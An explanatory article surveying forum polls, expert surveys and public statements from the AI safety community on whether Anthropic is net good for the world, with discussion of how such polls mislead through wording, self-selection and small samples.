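# Polls and public statements on whether Anthropic is good for the world, as judged by the AI safety community

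## What is being judged, and by whom

Anthropic is an American company that builds large AI models, sells them under the name Claude, and describes itself as an AI safety and research company. It grew out of the AI safety community, a loose group of researchers, policy workers, funders, campaigners and forum writers who work on the risk that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Members of that community now disagree about whether Anthropic has made such a catastrophe more or less likely.

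### The company and its theory of how it helps

Seven former employees of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei. Former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the group left mainly because it thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and did not trust them with such a powerful technology. Some also mentioned personal conflict between Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees by November 2026, when its shares began trading on the Nasdaq. It was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day of trading.

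Anthropic is legally a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose. The original 2021 charter, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), committed the company to developing advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". The current version refers to humanity's long-term benefit.

Anthropic's theory of change, or how it expects its work to lead to a safer outcome, starts from the premise that powerful AI will arrive whether or not Anthropic takes part. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei called the technology's progress inexorable but said that people can still change the order in which they build things and how they deploy them.

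Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives four reasons why safety researchers need frontier models, those at or near the highest capability reached so far. The worst problems may appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers have to see how each method holds up as models grow. And if large models prove very dangerous, only work on large models can provide convincing evidence of it. The document also acknowledges that research done for safety could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. As a sign of its restraint, the company pointed out that it had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research, releasing it only once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed.

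The last step is that Anthropic shows a careful company can also succeed commercially, and its rivals follow its example. Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* lists among the company's values the aim to "ignite a race to the top on safety", in which developers have to compete over whose systems are safest. In October 2026 Dario Amodei restated the idea in a reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, and added that it works far better when the company practising it is at the frontier. Mowshowitz's blog post on the exchange, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), reprints the reply.

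Calvin had listed several concerns, including $500 billion of deals for computing power and a revised safety policy that drops the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own. Amodei answered that much of the list follows from the theory of change, and offered his own list of sacrifices Anthropic had made, including support for California's AI safety law SB 53 and strict filters against the misuse of Claude for biological weapons. Most of Amodei's examples do show Anthropic giving something up, but the race to the top also requires rivals to change what they do, and of these two examples only the law clearly affects them. The exchange also shows why more facts about the company seldom settle the argument. Whether someone sees the computing deals as harm or as a necessary part of doing good depends on whether they already accept the theory.

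Whether Anthropic is good for the world depends as much on how hard it is to make AI safe as on anything the company does. *Core views* says safety could turn out to be easy, hard but achievable, or essentially impossible. In the last case, it says, Anthropic's job would be to gather the evidence and raise the alarm. A commenter in *Vote on Anthropic Topics to Discuss*, a 2024 thread on LessWrong (a forum for writing on rationality and AI risk), doubted that Anthropic could do this. The commenter argued that warning signs will probably be ambiguous and that a company that stops for each of them will lose its investors, so the strategy works only if safety is fairly easy and keeps pace with capability. The same commenter asked whether Anthropic should still scale up as fast if it were the only leading developer and nobody could catch up. Anyone who says no, as the commenter did, thinks the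 case for speed rests on competition from rivals and hardly at all on the needs of research.

### Net impact and counterfactual impact

An organisation's net impact is the good it does minus the harm, which here mainly means its effect on the chance that advanced AI ends in catastrophe. Its counterfactual impact is the difference between the actual world and the world if the organisation had never existed. Most people who call Anthropic "net positive" or "net negative" have a comparison like one of these in mind, though they do not always say which.

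The choice of comparison can change the answer. One item that LessWrong users could vote on in *Vote on Anthropic Topics to Discuss* reads: "I think Anthropic's counterfactual impact in the world has been net positive in expectation." ("In expectation" means on average over the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.) The item leaves open what the founders would have done instead. An item in another LessWrong thread, *Poll For Topics of Discussion and Disagreement*, closes the gap with a joke. It imagines a time-traveller who pays the founders $10 billion each, just before they start the company, to drop the plan and leave the industry for 30 years. (The item asks whether at least one of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind comes out well by this test, so a vote for it need not be a vote for Anthropic.)

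What Anthropic's founders would otherwise have done matters because of their expertise. Members of the founding team had worked out the scaling laws, which predict how models improve with size and data, and had led the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI. If they had stayed there, OpenAI would have kept that expertise and the world would have had one fewer frontier company. If they had left the field, there would also have been one fewer company, and the field would have lost their expertise. A person could reasonably think that founding Anthropic was better for the world than staying at OpenAI but worse than leaving the field.

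Much of the alleged harm comes from race dynamics, the pressure on competing developers to move faster and take less care because rivals might get ahead. The LessWrong commenter who doubted the strategy believed that Anthropic's existence had sped up the race and lowered humanity's chances. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, a user replying to Samin, an AI safety campaigner, took the opposite view, arguing that investors would have funded the same research anyway through OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta, and that those companies would have lobbied harder against regulation. Neither side offered a measurement, which would be hard to make because there is no history without Anthropic to compare with.

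### Five questions that people run together

Polls, essays and signed statements about Anthropic ask at least five different things:

1. Has Anthropic's existence made the world better than it would have been?
2. Is Anthropic better than its rivals?
3. Does it behave responsibly?
4. Should a person who cares about safety work there?
5. Is it good at the margin, from now on, given that it already exists?

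Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left the EA-aligned funder Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025, answered several of these questions separately. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* compares the AI industry with and without the company. Carlsmith felt worse about the version without it and concluded that Anthropic was net positive in expectation, though he was less sure of this than he would like. He said that this did not decide whether he should take the job, since he knew people who, in his view, did good work inside institutions much more likely than Anthropic to be net negative. He also felt more comfortable joining Anthropic than some of its competitors, a comparative judgement that would hold even if all of them did harm. Counting his move as a vote for Anthropic would therefore misrepresent his reasons for joining, even though he did judge the company net positive.

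Samin wrote that Anthropic's part in the race makes everyone die sooner and with higher probability. He told people not to work there on capabilities (making models more powerful), but had no strong view on alignment work, which tries to make models pursue the goals people intend. The user who answered him asked for a distinction between how the company's work affects humanity's chances and whether its leaders sincerely care about those chances. That user was confident that the leaders care but unsure what effect the work has.

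*The MisAnthropic Statement*, which critics published around the share offering of November 2026, is about Anthropic's conduct. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, staff and the public while weakening its pledges, and declare that it is not a safe AI company. Signing the statement does not commit anyone to the view that the world would be better off had Anthropic never existed. A signatory could still prefer a world with Anthropic to one in which OpenAI and Google were the only companies at the frontier.

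A judgement at the margin is about whether Anthropic's next step is good for the world, apart from what the company has already done. A commenter in the 2024 LessWrong thread thought that Anthropic had done a lot of harm overall, by driving an arms race and distorting the incentives of people in AI safety, but did not think that releasing the Claude 3 models added much to either problem. Someone could just as consistently think that founding Anthropic was a good idea but that its next model is a bad one.

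The two questions people confuse most are whether Anthropic is better than its rivals and whether the world is better off with Anthropic than without it. An invented example shows how someone can answer yes to the first and no to the second. Suppose a woman puts the chance of catastrophe at 30 per cent in a world without Anthropic. She thinks everyone hurries with Anthropic in the race, and she puts the chance at 38 per cent if a rival is first to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and at 20 per cent if Anthropic is. She therefore thinks Anthropic is better than its rivals. But if she gives it only a one in three chance of being first, her overall figure is 32 per cent (two thirds of 38 plus one third of 20), which means she also thinks Anthropic's existence has made the world more dangerous.

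Small changes to these numbers reverse her verdict. If Anthropic has an even chance of being first, the total falls to 29 per cent, which is one reason its defenders care so much about its place at the frontier. The total is also about 29 per cent if Anthropic's chance stays at one in three but the race to the top makes its rivals somewhat safer, lowering their 38 to 34. Mowshowitz makes the same distinction without numbers, saying that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still fall short of what is needed.

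### The groups whose opinion is at issue

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that building superintelligence with present methods would kill everyone. On that view, extra care at one company changes little as long as the company keeps building. Writers on LessWrong have a similar outlook, though their views are less uniform. Lightcone Infrastructure, which Oliver Habryka leads, runs the forum, and many of the informal polls about Anthropic took place there.

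Effective altruist organisations include funders, career advisers and conference organisers, and some independent research groups have close ties to them. Anthropic hired many of its early staff from this world, so people in it are often judging friends and former colleagues. Academic machine learning is much larger and has looser ties to the rest of the community. Some professors work on catastrophic risk, others think such risk is far-fetched, and few have much reason to vote in a LessWrong thread.

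Campaigners for a pause want governments to slow or halt frontier development. Nolan reports that on the day the shares began trading, more than 100 protesters stood outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters and demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more powerful ones without human direction. The last group is the safety staff at the frontier labs, including Anthropic. They know the most about how the companies behave, but their pay, and often the value of their shares, depends on the employer they would be judging.

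People move between these groups, so a tally by affiliation depends on when it is taken. Carlsmith moved from a funder to Anthropic. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 over safety concerns and two months later was speaking to the protesters outside the company.

No membership list, licence or professional body defines who belongs to the AI safety community, so there is no agreed total for measuring "the community's view". Three hundred critics would be a majority of a community of 500 but a tenth of a community of 3,000. Either size is defensible, depending on whether one counts full-time specialists or everyone who takes the risk seriously. Signature lists do not help much, because signing a statement does not show that someone belongs to the community. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, signed the MisAnthropic Statement, but so did the mathematician Peter Scholze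 and Guillaume Verdon, who is known for urging faster AI development.

Press quotations have the same weakness. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. This is good evidence of alarm among people Adler knows, but readers cannot tell how many people that is or who they are. It is also a less clear verdict than it sounds, because someone who thought Anthropic was the most careful developer could still agree with it if they expected Anthropic to reach superintelligence first.

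Two kinds of error affect nearly every attempt to count opinions. Selection bias arises when the people counted differ systematically from the group being studied, as they would if a forum's most active critics stood in for the whole field. Preference falsification occurs when people misstate their views in public, or stay silent, because they expect candor to harm them. Carlsmith conceded that informal pressure might affect what he says, even though he and Anthropic agreed before he joined that he could write freely about anything except his work there. Writing about that work needs the company's approval.

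## Forum polls open to anyone

In March 2024, soon after Anthropic released its Claude 3 models, LessWrong users could vote on 28 statements in *Vote on Anthropic Topics to Discuss*, including one that the company's counterfactual impact had been net positive in expectation. The organisers wanted to find subjects worth debating, and wrote in the instructions that the goal was to show where interest and disagreement lay. People later cited the votes as an estimate of what the AI safety community believed, though the organisers had not intended them as one.

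### How the LessWrong poll worked

Users could agree or disagree with any statement by adding a public react that showed their name. They could also upvote a statement to show that they wanted to read a discussion of it, so a statement could appear near the top of the page even if few users agreed with it. Any user could add a statement.

Someone who worked on the site explained there that the poll was an ordinary comment thread with different styling. There was no set list of voters, and users reacted to as many statements as they liked. The group that judged Anthropic's net impact may therefore have differed from the group that judged the release of Claude 3, which alone could produce a gap between the two results.

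Anyone could add statements, so the list reflected that week's news. Five of the 28 statements were about whether Anthropic had promised not to push the frontier of AI capability, a dispute the release had started. Others were about Claude's willingness to be creative, its absence from the European Union, and whether the voter had switched to a Claude subscription.

A user of *Poll For Topics of Discussion and Disagreement*, the 2023 thread that used the same format, had asked the organisers to collect all the statements before voting opened, since early ones got more readers, and to hide the votes from people who had not finished voting. Despite trying hard, the user found it difficult not to be swayed by the counts and by the names of those who agreed or disagreed. The 2024 poll made neither change. Visible names matter more when the subject is a company where many voters have friends or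 might want a job.

### What voters could mean by "net positive"

The counts for each statement appear in the react buttons beside it, which copies of the thread on other sites omit. Nobody in the discussion wrote down the tallies on net impact or on whether Anthropic had brought forward the date of superintelligence. Users can change their reacts later, so a citation of either figure should include the date it was read.

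One statement in the poll originally read that Anthropic's staff had told people they were committed not to "advance the frontier" with a product launch. A user pointed out that the word "meaningfully" was missing. The person who wrote the statement restored it, and a voter then switched from disagreeing to agreeing. The version without the word later appeared on the list as a separate item. That one word changed a vote on a question of fact, and "net positive in expectation" is open to much more interpretation.

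For example, a voter might confuse the expected effect with its likely direction. Suppose someone thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that Anthropic has lowered the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, and a 30 per cent chance that it has raised the risk by four points. They think Anthropic has probably helped, but the expected change is an increase in risk of half a point (0.3 × 4 minus 0.7 × 1), so they should vote "disagree" on the statement as written. A voter with the same beliefs who skips the last two words of the statement will vote "agree".

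A react also doesn't show how sure the voter is. In the 2023 thread, a user commenting on a similar item about effective altruism put the chance that the movement was net negative at about 52 per cent and net positive at 48, with wide error bars. The user suggested asking whether the chance was above 60 per cent, so that people close to even would not count as critics. The statement on Anthropic's net impact had no such threshold, so someone who leaned slightly towards disagreeing and someone certain that the company is a disaster would each add one disagreement.

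### The vote on Claude 3

One commenter, who thought the release of Claude 3 was fine, noted that the comment saying so had received many agreeing votes, while the poll statement "Deploying Claude 3 increased AI risk" had received a lot of disagreement. The commenter wondered whether everyone agreed that the release was fine.

That reading soon turned up elsewhere. In the discussion under *Anthropic AI made the right call*, a LessWrong post defending the release, a commenter cited the poll as evidence that most users thought the release reasonable. Another user objected. In this user's view, releasing Claude 3 broke Anthropic's earlier commitments and was therefore unreasonable, whether or not it had directly increased risk, and it would be sad if people took the vote as approval. The first commenter apologised for using the poll to support a different proposition and corrected the comment.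 It now says that most users don't think deploying Claude 3 increased AI risk. (Even this goes a little too far, since most LessWrong users never voted.)

People also had different reasons for thinking that the release did little harm. One commenter in the poll thread thought the only reason it was not very dangerous was that the published benchmark results had exaggerated Claude 3's lead. *Anthropic AI made the right call* argues that a strong Claude is good because it makes the whole industry less attractive to investors. By this argument, if OpenAI alone had the best models, it could charge high prices, and investors would put a lot of money into it. With several comparable companies, investors cannot tell who will win, so they split their money and expect thinner profits.

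Both would disagree that Claude 3 increased risk, but the economic argument, unlike the point about benchmarks, counts in Anthropic's favour overall. Even the critic who blamed Anthropic for an arms race saw little extra harm in this release. The vote on Claude 3 therefore cannot replace the missing tally on Anthropic's net impact.

A third commenter in the poll thread did think the release was harmful, and guessed that Claude 3 would bring forward OpenAI's next generation of models by about three months. The commenter expected the arrival of human-level AI to move forward by even more, because each release draws in more investment and persuades more people that AI is unlike other technologies. The poll statement left voters to decide for themselves what "increased AI risk" meant, and this commenter gave it a specific meaning, the faster development of AI.

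### Would Anthropic ever pause?

Five statements in the LessWrong poll were about whether Anthropic would pause or stop development. On three of them, voters could say whether they saw a greater than 10 per cent chance that safety evaluations would lead Anthropic to pause for any length of time, for at least six months, or for at least a year. The fourth used a 50 per cent threshold for a pause of at least six months. The fifth was about a greater than 10 per cent chance that Anthropic would stop completely and then try to persuade other developers to stop too.

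These statements bear on net impact because Anthropic says its purpose includes raising the alarm if safety proves impossible. They can also be checked for consistency, unlike the statement on net impact. Anyone who gives a year-long pause more than a 10 per cent chance must give a six-month pause at least the same chance, so agreement should fall as the pause gets longer. If it does not, either different people voted on each statement or some voters misread them.

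Voters still had to decide what counts as a pause. One wrote that dropping an unsafe line of products and scaling up a different kind of model would not count, but that halting all work on new capabilities and letting a rival get ahead would, even if Anthropic kept improving its existing products. Another put the chance of a pause above 10 per cent if the definition included a complete halt and below 10 per cent if it did not.

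A participant suggested turning these statements into prediction markets, where people bet on an outcome and the price estimates its probability, and another user created some. Forecasters on the site Metaculus had already been working on similar questions. *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models* (jleibowich and will_aldred, 2023) asked whether the leading developers would halt work on a model before 2025 after finding that it could do something dangerous. The question drew 52 forecasters and resolved to "No" for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The LessWrong statements set no deadline, so this result doesn't contradict voters who expected a later pause.

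Habryka opened a market on the play-money site Manifold, *Will Anthropic's RSP security commitments...*, on whether promises Anthropic had made by October 2023 would lead it to hold off building larger models for at least a month. Anthropic's responsible scaling policy (RSP) ties the development of more dangerous models to stronger safeguards. The promises covered security measures that Anthropic said it needed before developing models at the policy's third danger level. Habryka, a critic of the company, and Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher there, would have to agree on how to settle the market. The price was 21 per cent in an earlier copy of the market and 11 per cent in a later one.

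A low price here can reflect opposite opinions of Anthropic. Some traders may have expected the company to ignore or reinterpret its commitments when they became inconvenient. Others may have expected it to finish the security work in time and so have no reason to pause. Forecasts like these have the advantage that events eventually settle them, which won't happen with the question of whether the world is better off with Anthropic in it.

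### The EA Forum polls of August 2025

Two polls held in August 2025 on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, give indirect evidence because neither named Anthropic. Denkenberger (2025), in *Polls on De/Accelerating AI*, wanted to settle where effective altruists stood on speeding up or slowing down AI, because people at both ends of that debate were claiming that effective altruists stood at the other end.

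The larger poll asked about policy and drew 39 votes. Users placed themselves on a line with 21 positions, from subsidising superintelligence everywhere without regulation to never building AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do anything a person can). Position 6 was accelerating AGI in a safer American lab, with subsidies and no regulation. Position 8 was a responsible scaling policy or something similar, and position 18 was pausing now if the whole world did so. The table gives Denkenberger's summary of the result, with vote counts calculated from the percentages and a margin of error in the last column.

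| Position | Votes | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never build AGI | 5 | 13% | 6–27% |
| Pause now in some form | 10 | 26% | 15–41% |
| Pause at a particular event or threshold | 8 | 21% | 11–36% |
| Some other regulation | 12 | 31% | 19–46% |
| Neutral | 2 | 5% | 1–17% |
| Accelerate in a safe US lab | 2 | 5% | 1–17% |

Denkenberger concluded that the median respondent wanted strong regulation or a pause triggered by some event, and that there was more evidence that effective altruists wanted to stop or pause AI than that they wanted to speed it up. The second conclusion holds for the people who voted, of whom 15 wanted a pause now or no AGI at all and two wanted acceleration.

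Those two chose a position that combines a safer lab with subsidies and no regulation, so they are not necessarily Anthropic's supporters. Amodei would not fit that position, because he counts support for a state safety law among Anthropic's sacrifices. A responsible scaling policy is closer to what Anthropic has advocated, and voters who favoured one are somewhere among the 31 per cent who wanted other regulation. A vote to pause every developer is not necessarily a vote against Anthropic.

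The reasons people gave had little to do with any particular company. In the comments, Denkenberger assumed that dangers other than AI carry a 0.1 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe each year, and that building superintelligence now carries a 10 per cent chance. Waiting ten years would then add about one percentage point of risk from other sources, so the delay would reduce the total risk only if it brought the danger from AI below about 9 per cent. Two people who agree completely about Anthropic could vote far apart because they disagree about how much a delay would reduce the danger from AI.

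The order of the positions also caused trouble. The poll placed pausing if AI causes mass unemployment further along the line than regulating AI so heavily that progress becomes very slow, though a person could easily favour the pause and reject the heavy regulation. One voter, Arepo, weakly favoured moderate regulation and realised after voting that some of the conditional pauses further along also appealed to them. Denkenberger had warned that voters might have to average their views to find a place on the line, and averaging can put someone at a position they do not hold.

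### How much 39 votes can show

The five votes for never building AGI are a good case for working out the role of chance. If the 39 voters were a random sample of EA Forum users, the true share who hold that view could differ a good deal from 13 per cent. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives the range of true shares that are reasonably compatible with the result. With *p* for the observed share, *n* for the number of votes and *z* = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, its midpoint and half-width are:

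- midpoint = (*p* + *z*²/2*n*) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)
- half-width = *z* / (1 + *z*²/*n*) × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)

For 5 votes out of 39, *p* is 0.128. The midpoint is 0.162 and the half-width is 0.106, so the interval runs from about 6 to 27 per cent. The midpoint is higher than the observed share because the method moves estimates from small samples towards one half. The simpler textbook formula, which takes the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unsuitable here because it would give a range that starts below zero for the two votes in favour of acceleration.

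By the same calculation, the 15 voters who wanted a pause now or no AGI at all make up 38 per cent, with an interval from 25 to 54. Adding those who would pause at some event or threshold brings the total to 23 votes, or 59 per cent, with an interval from 43 to 73. Because that interval extends below 50 per cent, the poll could not establish that most forum users wanted some kind of pause, even with a perfectly random sample.

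The voters chose themselves, so the sample was far from random. If 10 per cent of forum users thought nobody should ever build AGI, and they were twice as likely as the others to answer a poll about it, they would cast about 18 per cent of the votes (0.2 out of 1.1). A hundred times as many voters would shrink the interval to about one point either side of 18 per cent, well away from the true figure of 10 per cent. Denkenberger acknowledged that the voters were a tiny subset of effective altruists and that the bias could be large. Another forum user pointed out that no large donors and nobody from Open Philanthropy had taken part.

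With so few votes, one voter's reading of the scale can also shift the result. A voter called bhrdwj explained that they had voted at the far end of the line to stress how badly the world needed enough slowdown and coordination, not to call for a total shutdown. If that vote is among the five for never building AGI, only four people held that view, and the share falls to 10 per cent.

### Working at a lab, and investing in one

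The smaller EA Forum poll, with 27 votes, asked what individuals may do. Its scale had 11 positions, from accepting a job in capabilities research at a less safe lab to accepting only work or donations aimed at a pause. Between 67 and 74 per cent of voters thought it was acceptable to work at an AI lab in some role. The figure is a range because some voters placed themselves between two marked positions. About half of them accepted capabilities work, and the other half only safety work. About 26 per cent appeared to think it wrong to invest in AI companies, 15 per cent thought it wrong to pay for AI, and 7 per cent thought it wrong to use it at all.

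These voters look more tolerant of the labs than the policy poll would suggest. Denkenberger thought the wording might explain the difference, since one poll was about what would be best for the world and the other about what is permissible. Jason, a voter who also made the point about permissibility, accepted safety work at a safer lab, was unsure about a less safe one, and did not accept investing. In the policy poll, Jason's view was closest to making AI progress very slow. These answers are consistent, because a person can want the whole industry to slow down and still see nothing wrong with someone doing safety research in it.

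The scale also relied on the assumption that a job at a safer lab is easier to defend than one at a less safe lab. Denkenberger argued, however, that a safety-minded person who joins a less safe lab to work on safety probably does good that would not happen otherwise. Anyone who agrees might think Anthropic the better company and still advise a friend to join a rival. The poll did not specify which labs were "safer", so a voter who did not count Anthropic among them could accept jobs at safer labs without approving of Anthropic.

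### What a slider measures

In June 2026, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward asked EA Forum users about seven statements on AI alignment, including whether alignment to humans would prevent moral catastrophes for animals and whether researchers neglect specific values in favour of control (*Community Polls on Alignment Controversies*). None of the statements was about a company, so the polls are not direct evidence for or against Anthropic. The comments do show how differently people use a scale from full disagreement to full agreement.

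Tidmarsh treated the agreement scale as a scale of probability. When a voter objected to the claim that a world with many competing AI powers "will" lose most of its value, Tidmarsh replied that full agreement meant "definitely true" and 30 per cent disagreement meant "probably not". Dawn Drescher used the scale partly to express severity, and felt that even the maximum was an understatement because she feared a much worse outcome than the one described. Max Clarke neither agreed nor disagreed that robust alignment requires work during pretraining, the first and longest stage of a model's training, because he thought the two were unrelated. Tidmarsh replied that Clarke should therefore disagree strongly.

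A future poll that used such a slider to rate Anthropic's net impact would have the same problem. Voters might choose the middle because they have no idea whether the company has helped, because they are confident it has made almost no difference, or because they think it has done enormous good and enormous harm in equal measure. An average near the middle would look like indifference in all three cases. Asking separately about the direction of the effect, its size and the voter's confidence would distinguish these views.

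### When the question leaves out an answer

Hubinger also posted an open call on LessWrong around the turn of 2025, asking what Anthropic should do differently. He worked on the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team, whose job includes finding where Anthropic may be making mistakes about safety. He said users were welcome to reply that Anthropic should simply shut down, but that he had heard this before and would not find it very useful.

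The request was sensible for someone looking for new ideas, and users offered many. They wanted Anthropic to appoint more independent members to the trust that oversees it, stop using non-disparagement agreements, and give outside evaluators more access to its models. Several wanted it to tell policymakers that the current path to AGI is unacceptably dangerous. One suggested recording everything that happens inside the company and publishing it after ten years.

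Hubinger had told people who wanted Anthropic gone that their answer was of little use, so many of them had no reason to write. A count of the replies would therefore show many constructive suggestions and might understate how many people in the community wanted Anthropic gone. Some gave a verdict anyway. One thought that Anthropic's contribution to safety probably did not make up for its contribution to the race. Another said that if the company could not survive without pushing the frontier, its closure would probably be a good thing. A third, who criticized its public communications, thought its technical research might make it slightly net positive compared with a world that had only OpenAI and DeepMind.

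## Surveys of invited experts

No published survey of AI safety professionals appears to include a question on whether Anthropic has done more good than harm. Organisers have asked them about the odds of extinction, when AGI will arrive and what the field should fund. The closest questions were about the leading labs as a group, taking jobs that advance AI, and how well each company handles safety.

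### The 2026 summit survey

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field of existential risk, surveyed people who were about to attend. They published the answers of the 59 respondents who agreed to this. (An Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote most of the published summary, and the organisers checked its claims by hand.)

The median respondent put the chance of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" at 25 per cent. The mean was 34 per cent, and answers ranged from 5 to 95. The median respondent gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2033. The organisers defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90 per cent of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than human workers.

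Respondents also rated whether the community should direct less or more effort to different areas, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The threat of people using AI to seize power, for instance to set up a permanent authoritarian state, averaged +0.78. Work on making the long-term future better averaged +0.51. The average for takeover by misaligned AI was slightly negative (−0.14), almost entirely because of respondents who expected AGI after 2032.

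The published results include no question about any lab, though a few answers are indirectly relevant. Respondents could choose up to three sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources, and corporate advocacy, which tries to change how companies behave, was among the most popular choices. This suggests that the people who chose it don't expect companies to do enough on their own. But someone who believes in Anthropic's race to the top could also have chosen it to put pressure on rivals.

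Technical safety research came tenth out of 14, chosen by 15 per cent. The question was about additional resources, and respondents may have thought that technical research already had plenty, some of it from the labs. The result is therefore not necessarily a rejection of Anthropic's strategy of building frontier models, which it defends mainly by arguing that safety research needs them.

One respondent wrote that most AI safety fellowships, which train people entering the field, act as internship programmes for the labs. The respondent thought this was fine but wanted the field to do more to attract experienced people who could start their own organisations.

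### Whom the organisers invited

A commenter objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with one cluster of ideas, given them memos to read by central members of that cluster, polled them, and then presented the result as the view of leaders in AI safety. The commenter guessed that this cluster represented about 30 per cent of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

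One organiser accepted that the event selected for a certain outlook but thought the memos had less influence than the critic implied. Many attendees had probably answered the survey before reading them, and after the first few recommendations the organisers had ranked the memos by attendees' votes.

Another commenter listed groups outside that cluster: MIRI and people with similar views, campaigners for a pause, academic machine learning researchers, researchers who study social and political risks, and a group around Anthropic that is more favourable to racing. An attendee thought about half of these groups were decently represented. The mix would matter a great deal for a question about Anthropic, since the list includes some of its harshest critics as well as people close to it.

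Even if the critic's guess is right and the invited cluster is 30 per cent of the field, a survey of it can't establish much about the field's overall view. Suppose 70 per cent of the cluster think Anthropic is net positive. They make up 21 per cent of the field, so the total share who think so could be anywhere from 21 to 91 per cent, depending on the views of everyone outside the cluster.

A small 2026 survey shows that the choice of panel can reverse a result. CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* compares 14 named researchers' answers with votes in open polls on the EA Forum. CaML, an organisation that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings, asked whether work on s-risks (risks of suffering on a vast scale) was more important at the margin than work on existential risks. On a scale from −5 to +5, the panel averaged +1.2 and the forum −1.2. CaML acknowledged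 that its panel was probably more interested in s-risks and animals than most alignment researchers are, and called for a more rigorous study of opinion in the field. The reported findings include no judgement of any AI lab.

Invited leaders may also influence one another. In August 2023 the organisers of the Meta Coordination Forum, a gathering of people who run effective altruism's shared institutions, surveyed 41 invitees about the movement and its relation to AI safety. On a scale from 1 (none) to 7 (total), respondents rated how much their organisations deferred to Open Philanthropy in setting priorities at 4.4 on average. If they deferred as much in their views of Anthropic, a survey of the same 41 people would collect far fewer independent judgements than answers. The organisers also surveyed AI safety experts, 19 of whom replied out of 54 contacted, about talent, infrastructure and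 the movement's role in the field, but did not ask them about the labs.

A poll about Anthropic that included AI experts in general would have a different problem, because it would partly measure whether they take catastrophic risk seriously at all. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 graduate students, academics and professionals, about a tenth of those he emailed. Only 9 per cent, or roughly ten people, were safety researchers. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, none about a company, on a scale from 1 to 5. Safety researchers averaged 1.57 on the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, while people in industry averaged 3.57. Someone who thinks the danger is overstated has little reason to judge Anthropic by its effect on that danger.

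### Whether creating the labs was a mistake

For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), Euan McLean of the research organisation FAR AI interviewed 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked whether the AI safety community had made any big mistakes. Five thought the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably bad. They worried that the labs had brought AGI closer and started a race in which developers would cut corners. Concern about safety had helped to motivate the founding of all three, and Daniel Filan compared this to people deeply worried about climate change founding the three biggest oil companies.

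At least five of the 17 respondents held this view, but that does not mean 29 per cent of experts think Anthropic is harmful. McLean had no fixed question about the labs, and he warned that respondents who did not raise a view did not necessarily reject it, so some of the other twelve may have shared this one. The judgement also covered three companies together, and a respondent could think better of one than of the others. Jamie Bernardi, for example, thought OpenAI might have been good overall because ChatGPT had brought AI to the attention of the public and policymakers.

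McLean chose interviewees for their variety of opinion and background, their seniority, and how easily he could reach them. He approached MIRI, but nobody there was available, so the interviews left out a group with some of the most pessimistic views. They did include Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who later asked LessWrong users how the company should change.

Three respondents thought the community was too close to the big AI companies. They worried that researchers at these companies had an interest in their own employer reaching AGI first, and that contracts limited what those researchers could say about their employer, sometimes for life. If they were right, anyone surveying the field about these companies should at least report employees' answers separately.

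### Advice about taking the jobs

80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, asked 22 people it considered well informed whether someone hoping to prevent an AI catastrophe should "be open to roles that also advance AI capabilities, or steer clear of them". It published the 11 replies in *Anonymous advice*. The page is undated, but one contributor refers to GPT-4 as a future model, so that answer was written before GPT-4's release in March 2023.

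At one end, a contributor argued that humanity did not know how to aim AGI, so capabilities work mainly hastened disaster. This person's rule was not to advance capabilities, and to keep any unavoidable advances private. At the other end, a contributor thought capabilities work at a large lab was probably net positive if it built good faith between the lab, its competitors and the public, because that would help the leading labs agree on rules and stop reckless newcomers. In between, a contributor wished the labs would slow down but still thought a junior employee's new skills would probably do more good than their work did harm.

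The ninth contributor gave the answer most relevant to Anthropic, though without naming it. They wrote that some organisations that talk a lot about safety have large teams accelerating capabilities, and that joining those teams is probably harmful, while safety teams at companies with worse reputations may do useful work. They also called it extremely irresponsible to speed up progress so that the most safety-minded developers reach AGI first. Anthropic makes a similar argument when it says that a careful company needs to be at the frontier.

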